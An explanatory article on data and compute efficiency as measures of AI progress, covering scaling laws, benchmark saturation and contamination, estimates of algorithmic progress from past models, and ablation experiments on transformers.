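# Data and Compute Efficiency as Measures of AI Progress

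## What efficiency measures count, and how they differ from benchmark scores

Data efficiency measures how much training data an AI system needs to reach a given level of performance, and compute efficiency measures how much computation it needs. These measures are an alternative to the usual way of tracking AI progress, which is to compare successive systems' scores on the same test.

Most of the evidence concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many values, called parameters, that training adjusts. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Post-training then refines the model, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Researchers describe the scale of training by the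 number of tokens in the training data and by the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. The most direct measure of what pretraining achieved is the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text held out from training, so a lower loss is better.

### Benchmark scores and their troubles

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for years the best-known benchmark for language models, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Guessing earns 25%, and human experts average about 90%. Such scores are easy to state but harder to predict. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4% on average. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.6% for the model Chinchilla in March 2022.

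Percentage scores are an awkward measure of progress. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. The first cuts errors about 500-fold, while the second cuts them by slightly less than half. Other tests use different units, so a forecaster has no obvious way to add up gains across them.

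A benchmark also stops separating the leading models once they all score near the top, which researchers call saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the noise expected from a finite number of questions. On 29 of them, the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the formula's settings. The formula treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, to stop a few huge tests from dominating, and under other settings fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band. The ranking from least to most saturated changed much less. The researchers also found no sign that hiding the test questions slows saturation, but this is thin evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

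Test questions can leak into training data even when they are hidden. Exact copies are fairly easy to search for. The paper *soft contamination* is about a harder case, where training text repeats the substance of a test question without sharing any sequence of words with it.

A developer can also raise a score without a leak, by training on tasks similar to the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of multistep mathematical reasoning. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training, on roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When only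 some of the older models received the extra training, they led the other older models by about the same margin.

Benchmark scores still have value. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the kind of task being tested acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and a customer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems has no reason to mind that it was trained on similar ones. Scores on a well-made test also reflect what users want done more closely than loss does, since nobody buys a model for its average error on held-out text. Akhtar and colleagues add that if a test is valid, scores clustered near the maximum may mean that the models have mastered the task.

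Efficiency measures share these problems with benchmark scores, because they hold performance constant and often use a benchmark to measure it. A 7-point lead at equal compute looks exactly like a gain in compute efficiency until someone gives the models equal practice on the kind of task the benchmark tests.

### Three efficiencies that can move apart

Compute efficiency is the performance a system reaches per unit of training compute. Data efficiency, which many researchers call sample efficiency, is the performance it reaches per unit of training data. Adaptation efficiency is how few examples or actions an already trained system needs to master an unfamiliar task. To compare a new method with an old one, researchers divide the compute or data the old method needs by the amount the new method needs to reach the same performance. The result is called an efficiency multiplier, and a value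 above 1 means the new method is more efficient.

Suppose the old method trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, reading each token once. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A new method reaches the same loss with 2 billion tokens, but it needs a model with 10 billion parameters and 30 passes over the data. The model processes 60 billion tokens, counting repeats, so the compute is 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. The new method therefore has a data efficiency multiplier of 10 and a compute efficiency multiplier of 1/30.

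Whether that counts as progress depends on whether data or compute is scarce. A company that can train on the whole web but has too few chips has no use for the new method. It might be the only method that works for someone building a translator for an ancient language that survives only in a limited number of fragments.

The example does not determine adaptation efficiency, because two models with the same loss could need very different numbers of rounds to learn a card game new to both. The researcher François Chollet put the ability to learn new tasks efficiently at the centre of his definition of intelligence. The line between adaptation efficiency and data efficiency depends on which data is counted. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, count transfer learning (training on one body of data to do better on another task)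 as a gain in data efficiency, because the target task then needs less data of its own. By that measure, a model that has trained on a trillion tokens and then learns a task from five examples is very data-efficient, but it looks very inefficient if the trillion tokens are counted too.

A similar ambiguity affects passes over the data. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014, matched the accuracy of its predecessor AlexNet with 11 times fewer passes over the training photographs. Each pass took about 2.6 times more compute, so GoogLeNet used 4.3 times less compute overall. Hernandez and Brown call the reduction in passes "data efficiency", but both networks learned from the same photographs, so the result doesn't show that GoogLeNet needed fewer of them.

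### How loss depends on model size and data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and proposed this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. Both terms shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. The formula assumes that the model never trains on the same text twice, so repeated text has to be treated differently.

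Compute ties the two together, because C, the training compute, is roughly 6ND. On a fixed budget a bigger model must read fewer tokens. Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that give the lowest loss for that budget. To find them, one substitutes D = C/(6N) into the formula and sets the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives the condition

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

At the optimum, a slightly larger model and slightly more data would lower the loss equally well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio of tokens to parameters scales with compute C as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). If a and b are about equal, that exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes.

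The constants took some repair. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the 20 that Hoffmann's team had actually used for Chinchilla. The refitted law is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

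and it implies about 20.

Data and compute can substitute for each other to some extent without any new method. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the refitted law, a model with half the data could reach the same loss if it had about 170 billion parameters, at 1.2 times the compute. With a fifth of the data, it would need over 3 trillion parameters and nearly 10 times the compute. With a tenth, no model size would be enough, because the data term alone (0.175) exceeds Chinchilla's size and data terms combined (0.157). The exact minimum is uncertain, at about a seventh of Chinchilla's data with the refitted constants and about a fifth with the original ones. A low data requirement is therefore not by itself evidence of a better method, since the developers may just have trained a bigger model.

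Chinchilla made the opposite trade, using more data to improve compute efficiency. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but it was a quarter of the size and was trained on over four times the data. It beat Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU. Under the refitted law, a compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute and about three times the tokens. That is a compute efficiency multiplier of about 2 and a data efficiency multiplier of about 1/3.

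*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the "compute-optimal" 20-to-1 ratio minimises only the training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately go far past it to get small models that are cheap to run. Under the refitted law, a model half Chinchilla's size could match its loss with 2.6 times the tokens and 1.3 times the training compute. This saves money for a developer serving millions of users, even though the smaller model is less efficient in both training data and training compute.

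### Reading a multiplier off two curves

The compute efficiency multiplier is the ratio between the amounts of training compute that an old method and a new one need to reach the same performance. On a graph of performance against training compute, a horizontal line at the chosen performance level crosses each method's curve at the compute it needs. A vertical line shows the difference in performance at equal compute. Data efficiency is the same kind of ratio, with tokens on the horizontal axis instead of compute.

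If the curves are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis, the multiplier is the same at every performance level, but often they are not parallel. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor E falls as C^−p under the old method and as C^−q under the new one, with q larger than p. The multiplier then grows in proportion to C^(1−p/q), where C is the old method's compute, so quoting a single figure means choosing a performance level, whether or not the choice is deliberate.

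Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the multiplier as a function of compute. They trained small transformers, the design nearly all current language models use, and small LSTMs, the transformer's predecessor. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss 3.4 above the assumed floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. Switching to Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters also brings a larger gain at larger scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts that gain at 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 (2019) and 4 times for models the size of PaLM (2022).

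Measured efficiency gains also depend on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all share one further improvement, which doubles compute efficiency at every size. The series gains about 63% a year in compute efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing after the initial doubling when compared with ordinary transformers. Both figures are right, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers shows whether researchers are still inventing better methods.

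Multipliers are also used to calculate effective compute, which Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines as training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain. If a developer uses 10 times as much compute as before and methods have become 3 times more efficient, effective compute has grown 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in computation by a 25-fold gain from better methods to estimate that the largest experiments of 2018 had 7.5 million times the effective compute of those of 2012. They called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, which is reasonable because the factor of 25 came from matching AlexNet's accuracy and the factor of 300,000 came from far larger systems. A multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another if the curves are not parallel.

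### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists have long judged methods for classic problems such as sorting by how many steps they take. In 2020, OpenAI applied a similar measure to neural networks in "AI and Efficiency", a post summarising Hernandez and Brown's work. OpenAI held performance fixed at AlexNet's level and tracked the compute needed to reach it, which fell 44-fold in seven years. It compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a unit of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012. OpenAI also noted a large gap in the method, which measures progress only after some system has reached the chosen level and so leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. It thought such new capabilities made up the larger share of conceptual progress.

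Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had asked earlier that year what would follow if AI came to need less data. They model better data efficiency in two simple ways, where f(d) is the performance a system reaches with an amount of data d. It can act like adding a fixed amount of data, f(d + c), as when a system brings knowledge from elsewhere, or like multiplying the data one has, f(k·d), as when each example becomes more informative. Adding the equivalent of a million examples doubles the effective data of a firm that has a million, but adds only 1% for a firm that has a hundred million. Multiplying increases both firms' effective data by the same factor.

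Tucker and colleagues expect improved data efficiency to have an access effect, in which more people can reach any given level of performance, and a performance effect, in which everyone does better with the data they already hold. They doubt that small firms would catch up with large ones as a result. A 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with more users, and if a product such as a self-driving car sells only above some threshold of reliability, the improvement may allow only data-rich firms to reach it. They are similarly cautious about the effect on misuse. One system could already make a deepfake from 32 video frames, and it would be far less worrying if it needed thousands of hours of footage, but defenders also gain access to better tools.

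They argue that multiplying everyone's data raises the value of each additional data point, which could strengthen the incentive to collect personal information. The claim about value looks doubtful, because under the scaling law above, multiplying D by k turns the data term into B/(k^b·D^b), so each extra token lowers the loss by less than it did before.

They also said they knew of no compilation for data efficiency like those that track AI performance over time, and they recommended that researchers build one.

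## Estimates of compute efficiency from records of past models

Most estimates of how fast compute efficiency grows come from records of models that companies and universities have already trained. Researchers collect each model's release date, training compute and performance, then estimate how much compute the same performance took in different years. This method is cheap because it doesn't require training large models, and it covers systems that people actually use. But developers choose their methods, budgets and data together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

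Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026 and sorted them into two approaches. The first, "lines on a graph", tracks over time the smallest amount of compute that has reached a fixed level of performance. The second, "fancy statistics", fits an equation relating compute, date and performance to all the models at once.

### Following the cheapest model at a fixed level

To draw such a line, researchers pick a performance level and find the first model that reached it. They then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any model before, and ignore the rest. When compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale against date, the slope of the line through these record-setting models gives the yearly gain in efficiency.

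Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They retrained most of these networks from public code. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet in 2014, and successive records raised that saving to 11-fold and then 21-fold in 2017, 25-fold in 2018 and 44-fold in 2019. The compute required halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Over the same period, Moore's law, the trend towards ever denser computer chips, brought an 11-fold gain.

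The factor of 44 depends on some small decisions. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes over the data, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the later networks' learning-rate schedules, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but hardly changed final accuracy.

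The compute needed to reach a harder ImageNet target fell at a similar rate, halving every 17 months. OpenAI found faster gains on other tasks: 61-fold in three years for English-to-French translation, 8-fold in one year for the game of Go, and 5-fold in three months for the video game Dota 2. The Dota gain would amount to 625-fold a year, which is not credible, because a trend drawn from two points mostly reflects how inefficient the first system was.

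The choice of target performance matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. An old design can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so newer designs save little compute. But the old design might be unable to reach a hard target with any amount of compute, in which case the saving has no limit.

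A related difficulty, which Anson Ho (2024) raises in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, is that the extra compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance may differ from the compute 2024 methods save in reaching 2020 performance. Records mostly show the saving, because hardly anyone uses 2020 methods with 2024 levels of compute.

### Fitting one equation to all the models

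Erdil and Besiroglu fitted an equation to more than a hundred ImageNet models, at the scales their developers had published, so they didn't have to pick a single level of accuracy at which to compare models. In the equation, accuracy rises along one S-shaped curve with effective compute and along another with effective data. Effective compute and effective data grow with the actual amounts of compute and data, and also with the calendar year. If a model matches the accuracy of one released a year earlier that used three times as much compute, compute efficiency has tripled in a year.

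"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" found that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which is a yearly gain of 1.4 to 8 times. It found no clear gain in the use of data, but this is weak evidence because the study had too few models to estimate the effect of data without prior assumptions about the size of that effect.

Ho, Besiroglu and others took the method to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered evaluations of over 400 models, of which 231, published between 2012 and 2023, came with all the details the method needs. Performance here means loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from Hoffmann's scaling law and let the model size N and the amount of data D count for more as the years pass:

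L = E + A/(N·e^(g(Y−Y₀)))^a + B/(D·e^(h(Y−Y₀)))^b

Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. Under this law, a model from date Y performs like a model from the reference date that has e^(g(Y−Y₀)) times as many parameters and e^(h(Y−Y₀)) times as much data. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the two growth rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

The fitted rates imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 each year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 each year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a similar median of 7.8 months. Their interval was much wider, at 1.5 to 17.6 months, and its lower end would mean a 256-fold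 gain each year.

This became the standard figure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study. The review by Ho, one of that study's lead researchers, gives a central estimate of 3 times a year for the same work, but the interval, recalculated with updated data, now runs from 1.5 to 64.

The estimated gain in compute efficiency compounds to about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The researchers never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between actual models, and could hardly have done so, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a modern compute budget. Better methods and larger compute budgets also arrived at the same time, so the records contain little variation that could separate their effects.

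The separate estimates of g and h are less reliable than the estimate of their sum. In the published fit, most of the efficiency gain came from data rather than parameters, but Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse this. Even a reliable value of h would not measure data efficiency alone, because h rises when developers choose better text as well as when models learn more from the same text.

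### When some labs are better than others

The augmented law assumes that all models released on the same date have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some labs have better methods than others, and that labs consider their own methods when deciding how much compute and data to use.

If labs with better methods use less data because they need less, the models trained on the most data will tend to come from labs with worse methods, and the fit will understate how much data helps. It will attribute some of the improvement from larger datasets to the date, so methods will appear to improve faster than they did. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the fit will overstate the effect of data and understate how fast methods improve.

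Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, with the true gain set at 45% a year. The estimated gain was 93% a year when better labs tended to use less data (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they tended to use more (+0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill also makes a rough guess at the size of the error. The exponent b is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit to past models. The fit gives the product of b and h, and h is calculated by dividing that product by b, so if b were nine times too small, h would be nine times too large. If the whole growth rate were overstated that much, the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

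The ninefold figure looks far too pessimistic, though. The preferred fit leaves out the floor E, so its two shrinking terms have to account for the whole loss, which requires smaller exponents. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, 1% more data would lower the whole loss of a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens by only about 0.06%. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.06, which is much closer to 0.04 than to 0.37. Whitfill presents the comparison as a first pass, and the general objection doesn't depend on it.

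Accounting for differences between labs partly solves this problem. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this by including a separate term for each major developer in its equation. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It estimates that the gain in compute efficiency shared by the whole field was 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

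The differences between developers were often larger than that. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently than small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times more efficiently. After adjusting for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was still 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Because efficiency varies so much within companies, using a single term for each company can only partly address Whitfill's point.

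Some of this spread arises because converting scores into compute turns modest differences in score into large differences in estimated efficiency. In Mertens and colleagues' fit, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by only about 2.2. A model that scores 50% where another scores 20% with the same compute therefore counts as 57 times more efficient.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

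Recent benchmarks tend to saturate within a year or two, which is too short for measuring a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability x, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope s, related by

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − d)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and s determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer searches for the values that best match all the scores together. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because other models were tested on both benchmarks.

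The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, which correspond to WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year.

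The index measures capability, so an efficiency estimate also needs to take account of compute. Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that one developer had trained in the same way at several sizes, and fitted

x = k·ln(compute) + q

Here k is how much capability extra compute brings, and q is the quality of the method. A value for k makes it possible to calculate q for every model and see how fast q rose. Among models at the frontier of capability, q rose by 0.297 a year. The average k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

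This figure is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The main estimate of k comes from only 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. LLaMA 2 alone implies a gain of 4 times a year, and LLaMA 3.1 alone implies 20 times. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different.

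Other analyses of the same data gave different estimates of the yearly improvement in compute efficiency. Drawing lines at fixed levels of capability gave estimates from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20 times. Estimating k from all the models together gave 2.7 times, which is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a pooled k includes some of the benefit of the methods.

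*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that compute efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. It uses a different measure of capability, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. The estimate also relies on the Llama 3.1 family, along with Qwen 2.5, so it is not a fully independent check.

### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

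The highest published figures are for what Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once some model has reached it. Catch-up progress is directly visible in the records of past models, unlike progress at the frontier, which is how much better the most capable models would become through improved methods alone, with compute held fixed.

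Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a separate line for each score level. The median line showed compute falling 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted more showed it falling about 60-fold a year.

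Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with far less compute, though nobody had made a huge discovery in that week. Still, excluding Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which have a reputation for wasting compute, only lowered the weighted average to 44-fold a year and left the median at 16-fold. Scher's overall guess for catch-up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

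Catching up is easier partly because followers know that the target is achievable. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Ho's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier language model, BERT, for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Distillation of this kind greatly helps a developer who wants to replicate an existing model with less compute, but it is much less helpful to one who wants to surpass every existing model.

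Mertens and colleagues found a similar gap within one dataset. They tracked the training compute of the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after an adjustment for guessing. It fell 50-fold among major developers in roughly two years, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Meanwhile, the training compute of the top-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale.

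The conclusion about the frontier may already be out of date. The last top model in the data is GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI reports that its successor, GPT-5, used less training compute because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a gain of about a year's normal progress without a larger training run.

A government worried about how soon many groups could copy a dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate. Using the rate of 60 times a year to predict how quickly the best models will improve would be a mistake.

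### Missing compute and flattering scores

Both methods require each model's training compute, which leading companies often keep secret. Outsiders then have to estimate it, and their errors don't simply average out. A fixed-level line runs through the models that reached the level with the least compute, so if someone underestimates a model's compute, that model is likely to set a false record. Models with overestimated compute mostly drop off the line, unless they were the first to reach the level.

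The usual compute figures cover only a model's final training run, so for a distilled model they leave out the stronger model that supplied its training examples. Ho and colleagues excluded models they believed were distilled, and putting them back lowered the central estimate of efficiency growth only from 6 times a year to 5. The small change is mildly reassuring, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so the remaining models may include some distilled ones.

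Post-training can bias the estimates in either direction. A study of pretraining loss misses whatever post-training adds, so it understates total progress. A study of benchmark scores includes some of the benefit, but if it counts only pretraining compute, it makes the newest models look more compute-efficient than they were. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which measures of training compute don't include. Ho's review lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. There is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a yearly trend.

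Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' estimated capability on benchmarks that leading labs had reported in their own publications with that on benchmarks the labs had not reported. Models were 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. This is small compared with a yearly gain of 0.55 units, but at a k of 0.168 it would equal the gain from doubling compute.

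Converting scores to compute makes tuning a serious problem for efficiency estimates in general. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced a 7-point lead to practice. If the relation between compute and score is like the one Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, a lead of that size, say from 30% to 37%, counts as a 2.5-fold gain in compute efficiency, which is nearly a year's progress by the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

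Every estimate here still relies on a benchmark, or on the loss on some collection of text, to determine when two models perform equally well. Combining 38 benchmarks makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the index doesn't measure abilities that none of them test.

### Cheaper training and cheaper use

Prices for using AI models have also fallen quickly, but partly because of cheaper chips and stronger competition, so they don't directly measure compute efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The factor was about 3 when the researchers included only models that anyone can download, to limit the effect of competition, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices.

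That remainder is a gain in the efficiency of running models. It can reduce training efficiency, as when developers train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal.

Training cost is also a poor measure of training efficiency. Hernandez and Brown describe a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The compute needed for that accuracy fell only about 10-fold between 2015 and 2019. Much of the saving in the contest came from cheaper cloud services and fuller use of the chips.

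Estimates of different things can agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar halving times: 8 months for pretraining, from Epoch AI; 6 months, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and 7.5 months for the cost of using models, from *The Price of Progress*.

### A best guess of ten times a year

The table converts the main estimates of training efficiency to yearly multipliers.

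| Source | Measure of performance | Models from | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2012–2022 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3, later 1.5–64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, shared progress only | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | not given |
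| Ho and colleagues | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |

The estimates in the table are higher for more recent models, but this is not good evidence that progress has sped up. The later studies also measured performance with benchmarks instead of loss, and their estimates began to include some gains from post-training and distillation.

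Ho's own best guess, in the review for Epoch AI, is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold, when all training compute is counted, including post-training. Ho supports an improvement of at least several-fold a year by comparing two OpenAI models. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year. Ho's higher estimate of 10-fold depends on a judgement about what the studies miss, and Ho admits that the number might change from one day to the next.

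Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) found that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude, and that this disagreement was the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI research could become self-accelerating.

A rate of 10 times a year would also make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data and from a few improvements that save more compute at larger scales, but release dates and benchmark scores aren't enough to show whether this is true.

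## Experiments on where the efficiency gains came from

Training experiments can separate causes of efficiency gains that are mixed together in the records of past models. Researchers train many small models, change one part of the method at a time, and measure how much compute each version needs to reach the same performance. This gives them more control, but only at small scale. The two main experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, less than a thousandth of the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

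### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by measuring its parts separately. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component from a working system to see how much worse it gets. In a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced components one at a time, mostly with older alternatives, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

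| Modern component | Alternative | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a way of rescaling signals | Layer normalisation | 1.09-fold |
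| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05-fold |

Together these components save less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate savings predicts that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern transformer, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. For the whole path from LSTMs to the modern transformer, multiplying the savings predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts weren't designed for it. The measured figures are imprecise, since comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7-fold for the Retro transformer and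 5.9-fold for the LSTM.

Some improvements are hard to test in tiny models, so the researchers took values from other work. They assumed gains of 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token passes through only part of the network), 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3-fold from better data. Multiplying these gains together and by 7.9 gives about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

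### Improvements that save more at larger scale

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent improvements, meaning changes in method whose efficiency multiplier grows with training compute. An ablation at one small size would badly understate their effect.

Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers and Retro transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They used the same web text for every model and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. As training compute C increased, the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, C^−0.089 for the Retro transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

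Because of the gap between 0.093 and 0.067, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over an LSTM by about 2.4. The advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiment, and it reaches 77-fold if the curves are extended to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared. The curves for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the components that changed after 2017 save about the same fraction of compute at any size. Replacing SGD with AdamW didn't noticeably change the slope either.

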